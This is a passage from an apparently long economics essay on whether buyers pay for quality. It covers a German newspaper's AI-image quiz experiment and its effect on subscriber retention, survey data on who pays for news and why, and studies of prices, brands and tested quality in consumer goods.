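- The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which, if any, were AI-generated.
- The control group saw similar pairs in which every picture was real, and had to say in which countries they had been taken.

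The control quiz matters because any quiz might remind people of the newspaper and bring them back to its website. Both quizzes took about four minutes, but the AI quiz was much harder. The treatment group got 28% of its questions right, barely better than guessing among four answers, while the control group got 88% right on its quiz. Only about 2% of the treatment group got all three questions right.

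After the quiz, participants answered questions about misinformation, their trust in various news sources and their willingness to pay. For about 6,000 of them, the researchers could also track subscriptions and visits to the website.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz | When measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern about misinformation | +0.31 standard deviations | after the quiz |
| Trust in news sources | −0.05 standard deviations | after the quiz |
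| Stated willingness to pay | −0.085, on an average of 21.0 | after the quiz |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's pages | +2.5% | over three days |
| Share still subscribing | +1.1 percentage points | after five months |

Trust fell even in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but only by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.91 out of 3. The 2025 version of the paper reports an overall fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations, which is still small.

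People in the treatment group trusted the paper slightly less but read it more. Visits rose 2.5%, or roughly one extra visit over three days for every three readers. By the second week the effect was small enough to be chance, and by the third it had shrunk by more than half.

The gap in subscriptions grew from 0.4 percentage points after two months, which could have been chance, to 0.7 after three, 0.8 after four and about 1.1 after five. By then about 4% of the control group had cancelled, compared with about 3% of the treatment group. Campante and colleagues describe this as a one-third drop in cancellations and value it at €456,000 a year to the newspaper. The effect comes from about 35 people in a treatment group of roughly 3,000, and the true gain could be anything from 0.3 to 2.1 points.

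The researchers also tested other explanations for the extra visits. The visits weren't to articles about AI and didn't come through social media. Frustration with a hard quiz doesn't seem to explain them either, because people in the control group who found their own quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy.

### Keeping subscribers without raising the price

Campante originally asked whether people would pay more, and on average they didn't offer to. Stated willingness to pay changed by −0.085 (standard error 0.184). The results don't include the unit, though euros a month would fit the average of 21.0. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 1.3%, whatever the unit. The experiment was large enough to make even a modest average premium unlikely, at least in what people said they would pay.

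In an account of the earlier version, *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, Price (2025) reports that willingness to pay rose by 3.5% among readers who struggled most to tell real images from generated ones. But if the average didn't rise, a gain in this group implies that other readers offered less. The comparison is also less reliable than the main result, because the researchers didn't choose who found the quiz hard. Campante and colleagues give the same warning about their other comparisons between readers who found the quiz hard and those who didn't.

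Retention can rise while the average value readers place on the newspaper stays flat, because retention depends on the few readers close to cancelling. Someone who values the newspaper at €40 a month and pays €20 will stay whether or not a quiz adds a euro to its value. If 11 readers in every 1,000 valued the paper at €10 more a month, the average would rise by 11 cents, far too little for this experiment to detect.

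Some of the subscribers who stayed may not have valued the newspaper more. The quiz brought people back to the website for a while, and people who have recently used a subscription may be less likely to cancel it. Whatever their reason, they kept paying, which is better evidence of demand than a survey answer. The newspaper gained by keeping more customers at the existing price rather than by charging more. Averaged over all 285,000 online subscribers, the gain from retention is worth about €1.60 per subscriber a year.

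### How a newspaper can gain while losing trust

In Campante and colleagues' model, readers want accurate information, know which outlet they are reading, and have some idea how reliable it is. Their demand for an outlet therefore falls as its expected errors, measured by a variance, increase. Akerlof's lemons model, by contrast, might suggest that fakes would hurt every seller of news, because buyers who can't tell true from false won't pay extra for the truth.

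A good newspaper can check pictures and sources before it publishes them, so AI fakes add less error to its news than to other outlets'. If fakes add an amount Δ to the errors of other outlets, they add only α × Δ to the newspaper's, where α is between 0 and 1. When α is low enough, demand for the newspaper rises. If fakes added the same amount of error to every outlet, demand for the best ones would fall, because their advantage would shrink.

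For illustration, suppose readers compare outlets by the ratio of their errors, and that the newspaper starts with an error of 1 and a social media feed with 4. Fakes then add 2 to the feed's error, raising it to 6:

| How well the newspaper filters out fakes | Newspaper's error | Feed's error | Newspaper's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fakes | 1.0 | 4 | 4 times |
| Not at all (α = 1) | 3.0 | 6 | 2 times |
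| Well (α = 0.25) | 1.5 | 6 | 4 times |
| Very well (α = 0.1) | 1.2 | 6 | 5 times |

In the last row, the newspaper is less accurate than it used to be, so readers are right to trust it a little less. They also have more reason to read it, because the alternative has become much worse. This matches the experiment, where trust fell and visits rose.

In an extension of the model, outlets also set their own prices, and the trustworthy ones can charge more and still sell more. The experiment did not vary the subscription price, so it didn't test that prediction, and the survey answers don't support it. The experiment didn't test α either. The newspaper itself ran the quiz, which may have suggested to readers that its journalists know how to spot fakes. A newspaper that frightened its readers without seeming better at detecting fakes than its rivals might not gain.

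The model also assumes that readers want accuracy above all. Chopra and colleagues' results suggest that this is only partly true of political news. A partisan outlet might keep followers who enjoy its slant even as it makes more errors.

### Beyond loyal subscribers

The participants were far from typical news readers. About 94% already subscribed to the newspaper, roughly half were 60 or older, and their trust in it was almost as high as the scale allowed. Even among them, the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers' visits didn't change. *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), the plan registered before the experiment, proposed comparing subscribers with non-subscribers, but only 1,004 non-subscribers took part, too few to detect an effect of this size. The experiment is therefore good evidence that worry about fakes can help a newspaper keep subscribers,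 but hardly any evidence that it brings in new ones.

The same worry might drive members of the wider public away from newspapers. Rasul (2025) notes in *It's All Fake News* that people who become sceptical of news outlets turn to alternative channels. In *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of 897 Canadian adults, some participants watched videos about how AI tools can create political disinformation or art. The videos made people more likely to call news stories false, but no better at telling true stories from false ones. Accuracy gives a publisher no advantage with readers who doubt its stories as much as other publishers' stories.

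The effect on trust may also depend on whom people blame. According to *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, most news coverage of misinformation blames social media, and in two experiments such coverage lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news. The German quiz did not include any blame, and trust in all news sources fell.

It is also uncertain whether the result applies to writing. The quiz showed people that they couldn't recognise AI-generated pictures. The detection experiments showed that most readers can't recognise generated prose either, so a quiz with articles might worry them just as much. But an invented quotation leaves no visual clue, and readers might doubt that even a good newspaper could catch it. In the model, that doubt would mean a higher α and a smaller gain for the newspaper.

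The worry doesn't seem to last. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different, smaller sample of 1,683 people and found no sign that the AI quiz had left them more concerned. The estimated difference was −0.017 standard deviations, and the interval around it excludes anything close to the original rise of 0.31. Both groups had by then seen AI-generated images elsewhere for another year, so the control group may have learned the same lesson without the quiz. If so, the newspaper may already have gained whatever it could from readers' concern, and repeating the quiz would have less effect.

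A much larger trial could show whether the effect on retention is real. In *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), Campante and colleagues registered a plan to divide about 150,000 *Süddeutsche Zeitung* subscribers into three equal groups. One would receive an email linking to an article with a quiz on how to recognise deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. Another would receive a link to an unrelated article, and the third no email. The trial ended on 1 October 2025, but the researchers don't appear to have published any results.

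With 50,000 people in each group, the trial should detect a difference in retention of about a third of a percentage point. The effect may still be too small to detect, because many people won't open the email. If a fifth of them read the article and it raised their retention by 1.1 points, the whole group's retention would rise by only 0.2 points. The registered outcomes are browsing and subscribing, so the trial won't measure whether readers would accept a higher price.

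## Surveys of who pays for news and why

Nearly everyone in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment already subscribed to the newspaper. Surveys also reach people who don't subscribe to anything, and record their reasons. The largest is the annual Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford University. For the 2026 edition, the polling company YouGov questioned 97,520 people in 48 countries, about 2,000 in each, between early January and late February.

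YouGov recruited respondents from online panels, used quotas for age, gender and region to make each sample resemble the population, and weighted the answers to census data. Online surveys miss people who don't use the internet, who in Australia tend to be older and less affluent (Park, McGuinness and colleagues, 2026, *Digital News Report*, Australian edition).

### How many people pay

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 17% of people paid for online news in the past year, across 20 countries where paywalls are fairly common. The share was 18% in 2025 and has been at about that level since 2022. AI-generated text spread widely in those years, and if it had driven many readers to paid news, the share should have risen. Park and colleagues think the cost of living is the most likely reason payment has stalled, so tight household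 budgets may have hidden some of that effect.

In Norway 40% of people pay for news and in Sweden 32% do, but in most other countries the share is between 10% and 20%. Ireland and Australia are the only countries outside the Nordic region above 20%, and the share in each has grown by about ten percentage points since 2020. All four of Ireland's major quality newspapers introduced paid access over the past decade, which the Reuters Institute thinks partly explains the growth there. Some of the difference between countries may therefore come from how commonly publishers charge for access.

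Small year-to-year changes mean little, because with 2,000 respondents, chance alone can move a figure of 16% by about 1.6 points in either direction. The first American survey of 2026 found that 13% had paid for news, and a repeat in March found 16%.

The survey also counts people as paying if they donate, buy single articles, get access free with a broadband contract or use access that somebody else paid for. In Australia, 23% of people counted as paying, but only 14% had an ongoing digital subscription of their own.

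### Most higher-income readers pay nothing

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 9,482 US adults whether they had directly paid or given money to a news source in the past year. *Few Americans pay for news when they encounter paywalls* (Tomasik and Lipka, 2025) reports that 17% had, rising to 30% in the highest income group. The Australian edition of the Digital News Report also compares payment by income and education, as does the University of Navarra's *Subscription, utility, and brand* (2026), which covers the Spanish part of the Digital News Report survey.

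| Country and measure | Higher income | Lower income | More educated | Less educated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, paid a news source directly | 30% | 8% | 27% | 9% |
| Spain, paid for online news | 13% | 9% | 13% | 6% |
| Australia, has an ongoing digital subscription | 17% | 12% | 22% | 8% |

70% of the highest-income Americans and 87% of higher-income Spaniards had not paid for news, and 83% of higher-income Australians had no ongoing subscription. The three surveys group people differently (the Australian figures for lower income and education include people in the middle), so the gaps can't be compared across rows. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News* reports a second American survey, of 3,560 adults in December 2025, which also found that 30% of upper-income people had paid.

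These figures are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim, that buyers who can afford quality reliably pay for it. Most higher-income Americans could presumably afford a digital newspaper, but most don't buy one. Some may read a subscription that a spouse pays for, which wouldn't be counted in Pew's question. Others may care a great deal about quality but find enough of it free, for example from a public broadcaster.

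Money may not be the main reason that richer people pay for news more often. Education made a bigger difference than income in Spain and Australia, and in Spain interest in the news made a bigger difference still. There, 20% of people who were extremely interested in news paid for it, compared with 4% of the uninterested. Educated people may pay because they follow the news more closely, and they also tend to earn more. To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow the same people as their incomes changed.

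Trust made little difference to whether Spaniards interested in the news paid for it. About 15% of those who trusted the news paid, compared with 13% of those who didn't trust it. If readers were paying mainly for accuracy, the gap should be wider. It was wider in Australia, where 30% of people who trusted the news paid, a far higher share than among those who distrusted it, but that comparison didn't account for people's interest in the news.

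### Fewer keen readers, still willing to pay

The Reuters Institute calls people who follow the news most often and with most interest "news lovers". Across all the countries it surveys, they fell from 29% of respondents in 2021 to 22% in 2026, while casual users rose from 16% to 25%. News lovers are about as likely to pay for news as before.

That steadiness may come partly from how the institute defines news lovers. Readers who lose interest leave the group and the keenest remain, so individual readers could become less willing to pay without lowering the group's average. For publishers, if the group is a quarter smaller and the same share of its members pay, it also contains a quarter fewer paying readers.

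AI chatbots could replace a subscription by summarising the news. About 10% of people now use them for news each week, and 38% of those users are news lovers. In Australia, though, 47% of people who get news from chatbots also pay for online news, twice the national rate. They probably pay because they want a lot of news from many sources. The survey can't show whether using a chatbot will eventually lead them to cancel.

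### What payers say they are paying for

In the 2026 survey, payers in selected countries chose all the reasons that applied to them. At least one direct benefit, such as useful content they couldn't get elsewhere, was chosen by 81%, and 46% chose at least one social reason or value, such as supporting journalism because it matters to society. The two figures add up to 127%, so at least 27% of payers chose both kinds. At most 19% chose only social reasons or values.

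Pew's December survey supports the same conclusion. Only 14% of upper-income Americans said individuals have a responsibility to pay for news, while 30% had paid. Even if all of that 14% paid for that reason, more than half of the upper-income payers had some other motive.

People's reasons for paying vary by country. In Finland, 86% of payers named a direct benefit and 52% wanted content they couldn't find elsewhere. In Canada, where people are about half as likely to pay, 63% gave a social reason, nearly double the Finnish share. The other Nordic countries resemble Finland. Richard Fletcher, who co-wrote the report, suggests in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people in the Nordic countries may not see journalism as under threat, and so feel less need to support it. He also warns that people find it hard to say exactly why they did something.

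Direct benefits are not the same as quality, and the list of reasons that Park and colleagues print has no option for better writing or more accurate reporting. The closest is the most popular answer, useful content that isn't available any other way, which 46% of Australian payers and 43% of payers across the 20 countries chose. But a reader could give that answer about a poorly written local paper that is the only one covering her town council. Among Australian payers, 39% wanted news without advertisements, 38% wanted something to read as a pastime, and 20% were taking advantage of a temporary discount.

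Some people pay for a newspaper mainly to get something other than news. By the end of 2025, only 12% of the *New York Times*'s subscribers were paying for news alone, and most had a package that also included extras such as puzzles and recipes.

Across the 20 countries, 56% of people who pay for news still pay traditional news organisations, the largest share for any kind of outlet. The figure is 80% in Britain but only 39% in France, where 34% pay outlets that exist only online, such as the investigative site Mediapart. These figures count people rather than the amounts they spend, and one person can pay more than one kind of outlet.

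Payments to individual journalists and commentators, often made through newsletter platforms such as Substack, reach writers most directly. Among people who pay for news, 29% in Canada and 21% in the United States make such payments. The US share is equivalent to about 3% of all adults in the country.

### Why most people don't pay

Tomasik and Lipka asked Americans who hadn't paid for news what their main reason was. Nearly half (49%) said they could find plenty of other news for free, and 32% said they weren't interested enough. Only 10% said news was too expensive, and 8% said it wasn't good enough to pay for.

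Publishers might welcome the last figure, since few people reject paid news as poor, but it also suggests that improving an already good newspaper would win over few non-payers directly. In Mussa and Rosen's model, a reader compares the price with the difference in quality between the paid version and the free one. Someone who answers that free news is plentiful may think the paid article is better, but not by enough to justify the price. The same person could truthfully have answered that it was too expensive, so the 10% probably understates how much price matters.

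Behaviour at paywalls fits this explanation. Of people who encounter paywalls, 53% typically look for the information elsewhere first, 32% give up, and only 1% pay. But someone who reaches a paywall wants one particular story, and a reader who regularly pays for another newspaper may never buy access this way.

Readers who value several outlets may not pay for all of them. One man in Pew Research Center's focus groups said he liked many writers but couldn't pay $5 to each of 20 people. His willingness to pay for any one writer could depend on how many others also charge.

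People sometimes pay for news even when free news is available. Fletcher and Nielsen's six-country comparison, *Paying for Online News* (2017), found no support for the idea that using free public-service news leads people to regard zero as the normal price. It also found that people who paid for printed newspapers were more likely to pay online, apparently because they were used to news having a price. In Ireland, payment has grown even though two free public broadcasters, RTÉ and the BBC, are among the top five online news sources.

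### Prices people pay and prices they name

Many subscribers don't pay the advertised price. The Reuters Institute's *How much do people pay for online news?* (2024) asked subscribers roughly how much they paid each month and compared their answers with the full price of a standard digital subscription. Across 20 countries, 41% were paying less than full price. The share was 46% in the United States and 78% in Poland, while in Sweden 65% paid the full price or more. Subscribers may have misremembered what they paid, but long, cheap trials are common, especially in the United States.

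A discount can attract people who don't value the newspaper much. A former subscriber to the *Cincinnati Enquirer* told the researchers that she had signed up only because it cost $1 and never really used it. In the 2023 survey, 28% of American subscribers and 17% of British ones had cancelled at least one news subscription in the past year. If new trial subscribers replace those who leave, the total can stay level while few people pay full price.

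Among people who didn't subscribe, 57% said in 2024 that they wouldn't consider paying anything. The share was 69% in Britain and 45% in Norway. Most of the others named small sums. In Finland, for example, half of non-subscribers would consider paying up to €10 a month. Press Gazette's *Online news subscriptions stagnate amid jump in numbers saying they would never pay* reports that only 2% of non-payers across the 20 countries would pay as much as an average full-price subscription.

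Cheaper offers appeal to more people. WAN-IFRA's *Paying for news price and value under the spotlight* (2023) reports another Reuters Institute survey, in which 29% of American, 22% of German and 20% of British non-payers liked the idea of a cheaper package, a subscription shared with friends or family, or a bundle with extra content.

Many people who like an offer don't buy it. In 2024, 8% of British people paid for online news. If a fifth of the rest had bought one of these packages, the share would have risen to about 26%. The actual share in 2026 was 10%. Publishers may not have offered the deals that people had in mind, but some of those people probably wouldn't have bought them anyway. Wilczek, Schulte-Uentrop and Thurman cite a similar gap in a 2002 Hong Kong survey, in which 22% of respondents didn't rule out paying for online news in future but only 2.5% had ever done so.

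People often overstate what they would pay, perhaps because they want to look generous or well informed. Abel and Johnson's participants apparently did so for human writing. Someone who hopes a newspaper will stay free may instead give a price that is too low. Stated prices can also fail to reflect a change in behaviour, such as the drop in cancellations after the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s quiz.

### How the question changes the answer

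Researchers who study payment for news usually ask people whether they have paid, whether they intend to pay, or how much they would pay. A reader might have bought a $1 trial last year, have no plan to renew it, and be willing to pay $3 a month. She counts as a payer on the first question, a non-payer on the second, and a possible customer on the third, though at a price few newspapers offer.

O'Brien, Wellbrock and Kleer (2020), in *Content for Free?*, reviewed 37 articles on paying for journalism and identified 17 factors that influence payment. The University of Cologne's *Content for free when online readers are willing to pay for journalism* describes the results as often small and sometimes contradictory. Most of the factors researchers had studied were personal or demographic, such as age or income, so the articles contain more evidence about who pays than about what makes a newspaper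 worth paying for.

Newer surveys still disagree about whether older or younger people are more likely to pay for news. In Pew's American survey, people aged 65 and over were about twice as likely to have paid as those under 30 (25% against 12%). In Australia, people aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to pay, at 41%. The two countries may differ, but the surveys also asked different questions. Pew asked about money given directly to any news source, which would include a printed newspaper. The Australian question covered only online news and counted access that somebody else had paid for, perhaps a parent or an employer.

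None of these questions measures how much more readers pay for quality. A reader who pays $1 for a trial and one who pays $30 a month for the country's most careful newspaper both count once in the 17%. A reader who switches from a poor newspaper to a better one at twice the price doesn't change the figure.

The review found few studies that could measure a premium, such as experiments, tests with real payments and conjoint studies. In a conjoint study, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and several other features, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to them. Suppose a reader chooses a newspaper with two fact-checkers over an otherwise identical one without them when it costs $2 a month more, but not when it costs $4 more. The fact-checkers are then worth between $2 and $4 a month to her. She would have less reason to exaggerate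 what she would pay if the researchers made her buy one of the subscriptions she chose.

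## Household purchase records and the prices richer buyers pay

Richer people are more likely to pay for news, but the surveys don't show whether they choose better newspapers. Records for ordinary goods are much more detailed. US government interviewers have collected the prices households paid for cars and vacuum cleaners, and market researchers have recorded the barcodes on groceries bought by tens of thousands of families. Economists have used these records to study whether people with more money buy better things or only more expensive ones.

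### Quality Engel curves

An Engel curve plots households' spending on a good against their wealth. A rich household may spend more on televisions because it buys more of them or because it pays more for each. To separate the two, Bils and Klenow (2000), in *Quantifying Quality Growth*, used a "quality Engel curve", which plots the price paid per item against wealth among households that bought the good.

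They estimated a curve for each of 66 durable goods, from sofas to typewriters, using US surveys from 1980 to 1996 with 65,189 yearly household records. For each good they fitted

ln(price paid) = *a* + θ × ln(household spending) + adjustments

The slope θ is the percentage by which the price paid rises when household spending rises by 1%. "Spending" here means spending on nondurable goods such as food, which Bils and Klenow used as a stand-in for lasting income or wealth. They adjusted for the year, the region, and the size and ages of the family. Households report their spending imprecisely, which makes the slopes look too flat. To correct for this, Bils and Klenow used each household's spending in the first half of its survey year to predict its spending in the second half, which made the slopes slightly steeper.

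All 66 slopes were positive. The last column below is calculated from the slopes.

| Good | Slope | Extra price per item at twice the spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jewellery | 1.13 | 119% |
| Cars | 0.94 | 92% |
| Men's suits | 0.68 | 60% |
| Televisions | 0.41 | 33% |
| Vacuum cleaners | 0.24 | 18% |
| Microwave ovens | 0.16 | 12% |

The average slope was 0.57, or 0.76 if goods count in proportion to their share of consumers' budgets. Suppose one household spends $20,000 a year on nondurables and another spends $40,000. At a slope of 0.76, the second pays 2^0.76 = 1.69 times as much per item, so it pays about $508 where the first pays $300. (Bils and Klenow put the gap at 76%, which applies the slope directly to a doubling.)

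A household with twice the income would probably pay less than that, because richer households tend to save more. If doubling its income raised its spending by only 60%, it would pay 43% more per item, or about $429.

Richer households spent more on these goods. On average, 56% of the extra spending came from higher prices per item and the rest from larger quantities. If a higher price meant a better product, this would be strong evidence that richer people seek out and pay for quality.

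### Reading quality from the price

Bils and Klenow assumed that households "paying higher prices are buying higher quality goods", and they defined quality so that doubling it doubles the price. By that definition, a $28 hardback has twice the quality of a $14 paperback of the same novel, even though the text is identical. The assumption suits their purpose, which was to find out how much of a rise in prices is a rise in quality. But their method can't test whether richer buyers recognise quality, because it counts every expensive purchase as a good one.

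They considered whether sellers were overcharging the rich. They cite a 1996 study by Pinelopi Goldberg that found no link between a household's income and the price it paid for a given model of car. Richer households paid more because they chose different models. Average prices also rose faster between 1980 and 1996 for goods with steeper slopes (a correlation of 0.51), as they would if families traded up while the country grew richer. But families could be trading up for prestige. Jewellery has the steepest slope, and people often buy it to display their wealth.

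In a later paper, *Measuring the Growth from Better and Better Goods* (2004), Bils looked at sales as well as prices. When new models of cars, televisions and other electronics came out at higher prices, buyers shifted towards them. This is better evidence, since buyers who saw no improvement would have had little reason to pay more. But it is still usage-based, because it shows that buyers preferred the new models and not whether those models would have done better in a test.

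### What pharmacists and chefs buy

Some goods avoid the problem because their contents are identical. The American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own for $1.99, with the same active ingredient, dose and directions. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) studied choices like this one using records of more than 77 million shopping trips between 2004 and 2011. Shoppers created the records by scanning the barcodes of what they bought. Many also told the researchers their occupations and tried to name the active ingredients of five well-known headache remedies.

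If a lawyer buys a more expensive car than a nurse does, she may have recognised a better car, or she may just have more money to spend. No brand of aspirin is better than another, so someone who knows this has little reason to pay three times as much for one, however rich she is. If experts choose the store brand and other people with the same income don't, the others probably don't know the pills are the same. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore compared shoppers with similar incomes and family circumstances who used the same chain, in the same area and the same quarter of the year.

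The average shopper chose national brands for 26% of headache pills, while pharmacists chose them for only 9%. The 9% may overstate how often pharmacists want the national brand, because other family members shop too and stores sometimes run out of their own brand. Among pharmacists who lived alone, the figure was 5%.

With income and the other factors held constant, pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely than people outside health care to buy the store brand. The gap was almost as large among people who weren't currently working, so free samples and staff discounts don't explain it. Among shoppers who could name all five ingredients and considered store brands just as safe, the gap was only 3 points, which could be chance. This suggests that the difference came from knowledge rather than some other trait of people who work in medicine.

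Chefs behaved similarly when they bought salt, sugar and baking soda. They chose store brands 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average shopper, and the gap was 12 points after the same adjustments. The store brands cost only about 8% less, so less money was at stake. Health workers were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt and sugar, so they weren't thriftier in general. Chefs did buy more store-brand headache remedies, which is harder to explain by their knowledge of food.

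More knowledgeable shoppers bought more store-brand headache remedies, but richer households bought fewer, as did people in better-paid occupations outside health care. Differences in income obscured part of the effect of education. In the raw figures, people with a degree bought about as many store-brand pills as people who had started college but not finished. Among people with the same income, each further step in education went with more store-brand purchases.

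The richest buyers were more likely to pay extra for headache pills with no difference they could have measured. Some may have known this and not cared about $4. Others may have wanted reassurance, which is sometimes reasonable. In 2006, for example, a manufacturer recalled store-brand painkillers that might have contained metal fragments. Bronnenberg and colleagues also point out that a trusted brand can make a painkiller work better through the placebo effect, much as a high price can make wine more enjoyable.

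The result doesn't hold for every brand. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef lowered the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average, and for most products the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Chefs still buy many branded foods, presumably because the recipes differ and they prefer the branded versions. Expert knowledge seems to remove a brand's premium mainly where the branded product is no different from the alternative.

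Where knowledge of the product does remove the premium, sellers could lose a lot. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated what would happen if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and physicians do and prices stayed the same. The national brands' share of pills sold would fall from 26% to about 12%, and their makers' profits would fall by an amount equal to 19% of current total spending on headache remedies.

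### Paying more for the same barcode

Richer shoppers might also pay more for the same item. Broda, Leibtag and Weinstein (2009), in *The Role of Prices in Measuring the Poor's Living Standards*, tested this with the food purchases of about 40,000 American households in 2005. They compared prices only for items with the same barcode, such as a 32-ounce bottle of orange Gatorade. Households earning $80,000 paid 2% to 3% more than those earning $10,000. About a third of the gap came from shopping at more expensive chains. The rest came from differences in the prices households paid within the same chain, probably because poorer households bought more items on sale.

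That gap is much smaller than the one that comes from what people choose to buy. Broda and colleagues also report an analysis of a wider range of goods, based on 3,000 households' purchases in late 2003. Within narrow categories such as canned plums, the richest third of households paid about 33% more than the poorest third. Roughly 5 percentage points of this came from paying more for the same items and 28 from choosing more expensive ones.

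The analysis calls the larger part a "quality" effect, which has the same problem as Engel curves. Bayer and CVS aspirin have different barcodes, so if a rich shopper buys one and a poor shopper buys the other, the whole $4.30 difference counts as quality. The 28 points are therefore better read as the most that richer households could have paid for better products.

Fresh produce comes closer to showing that richer buyers pay for quality. The same product code can cover both a fresh banana and one that has sat on the shelf for days, and a store may charge less for the older one. The price paid for such goods rose about five times as fast with income as the price paid for packaged food. Broda and colleagues attribute about four fifths of that rise to poorer households buying lower-quality produce. This too is an inference from price, since nobody graded the produce, but shoppers can see a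 banana's condition before they buy it. If that inference is right, richer buyers are paying for quality they can see, as Mussa and Rosen's model predicts.

Fremstad (2010) objects that the sample over-represents poor households that compare prices carefully, and leaves out many people with disabilities, low literacy or no internet access. If those people pay more, the small gap in prices paid for identical goods could disappear or reverse. The much larger gap that comes from people choosing different products would be harder to explain this way.

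### Does a higher price buy a better test result?

Testing directly whether price follows quality requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the price, such as a laboratory score. Tellis and Wernerfelt (1987) combined many such comparisons in *Competitive Price and Quality Under Asymmetric Information* and found an average correlation of 0.27 between price and tested quality. If prices and scores both follow a bell curve, a buyer who always picks the more expensive of two products will get the better one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if she picked at random.

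Tellis and Wernerfelt wanted to explain why the correlation between price and quality varies so much between markets. In their model, some buyers know every seller's price and quality, while others know neither but can search. Price generally follows quality more closely as buyers become better informed. When too few buyers are informed, the correlation can turn negative, meaning more expensive products are worse on average. The studies they combined strongly supported this pattern. Researchers found that some expensive hot-air popcorn makers, for example, were worse than cheap ones.

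A low correlation means that a high price is a poor guide to how well a product works. It doesn't prove that buyers wasted their money. Someone may pay more for a kettle because she likes how it looks, which a laboratory test of boiling time doesn't measure.

A correlation between price and quality can also hide how reliably price predicts quality at each end of the price range. *Fooled by Heteroscedastic Randomness*, by de Langhe, van Osselaer and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.34 for laundry detergents. Cheap detergents were reliably poor, while expensive ones could be good or bad. Italian sparkling wines had a correlation of 0.60 and the opposite pattern, since expensive bottles were reliably good and cheap ones varied. Someone who pays more therefore gets only a chance of quality in a detergent but will probably get a good sparkling wine, though a cheaper bottle might have been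 as good. However, the wine scores came from critics at *Wine Enthusiast* magazine, and untrained drinkers in blind tastings showed no sign of sharing the preference for expensive bottles.

### User ratings and their defenders

Buyers who can't test a product often rely on other buyers' ratings. *Navigating by the stars* found that Amazon ratings agree poorly with *Consumer Reports* test scores. When two products were compared, the one with the higher rating did better in tests only 57% of the time, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). Ratings were therefore about as unreliable a guide to quality as price, although the figures for ratings and price come from different products and decades.

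The ratings didn't predict resale prices either. Reliable products hold their value, so the ratings should have predicted resale prices if they reflected reliability. Among products with equal test scores, more expensive products and premium brands still got higher ratings. A company can therefore get better reviews with a famous name and a high price, without improving its products.

Three commentaries appeared alongside the study. In *Imperfect Progress* (2016), Itamar Simonson called its conclusions overstated and argued that reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality and that few buyers consult *Consumer Reports*. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, considered the low correlation unsurprising, since reviewers differ in their needs and in how they use ratings. They added that a second source helps a buyer more when it doesn't repeat the first. Robert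 Kozinets objected that the study covered only a small part of what people get from the things they buy.

In *Star wars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) accepted Kozinets's point but rejected most of the other criticism. They replied to Simonson that objective performance does matter to consumers, and said that Winer and Fader had misunderstood their aims.

Winer and Fader's argument about separate sources works only if ratings contain information that buyers need, since random numbers wouldn't overlap with *Consumer Reports* either. Owners can probably judge a bicycle helmet's comfort, so their ratings may be useful for that. But the study also included smoke alarms and car seats, and most owners never find out how well those work in a fire or a crash. For credence goods like these, owner ratings can't replace tests, however many customers are satisfied. For products in general,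 The Fiscal Times reports that ratings agreed better with the test scores when more people had reviewed the product, so some of the mismatch came from small numbers of reviews.

Newer research suggests that high prices can also lower ratings. University of Colorado Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025) explains that people who pay more expect more, so expensive products can get lower ratings than they deserve. A famous brand might raise a rating while the pain of paying lowers it, and which effect is stronger might depend on the product.

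### What carries over to writing

No laboratory can score a novel, so nobody can calculate for fiction the kind of price-quality correlation that Tellis and Wernerfelt collected. Buyers also disagree about what counts as quality. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which about a third of consumers, for a typical product, disagreed with the majority about whether a difference was one of quality or taste. The share could well be higher for novels.

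The warning against judging quality by price also applies to books. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a 2001 study of online bookselling by Michael Smith and Erik Brynjolfsson as evidence of substantial brand premiums for identical books. As with Bayer aspirin, buyers paid extra for a brand, in this case the seller's, and not for better writing.

Tellis and Wernerfelt's explanation concerns what buyers know, so it should hold for writing even though their measurements can't be repeated for it. Prices should follow quality most closely when an editor repeatedly commissions the same writers and checks their work, and least when a tourist buys one guidebook to a city she will never visit again. A higher income wouldn't help her choose, though it might make her more willing to pay for a familiar name.

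The pharmacists' behaviour has mixed implications for writers. Editors and other expert buyers may be the most willing to pay for real differences in a text, as chefs are with many branded foods. But they may also be the first to stop paying when they judge a cheap generated text to be just as good.

Accuracy is the only part of writing that a researcher could test much as *Consumer Reports* tests a kettle. She could check the opening hours and addresses in fifty guidebooks and compare the number of errors in each book with its price.

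## How newspapers and books of higher quality have sold

Comparing the errors in guidebooks with their prices might reveal very little, because publishers charge about the same for most books in the same format. In *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010) collected sales figures for 244 hardcover fiction books published in the United States between 2001 and 2003. The middle 80% of list prices ranged from $23.00 to $25.95, a difference of 13%, while the middle 80% of average weekly sales ranged from 49 copies to 3,570, or 73 times as many.

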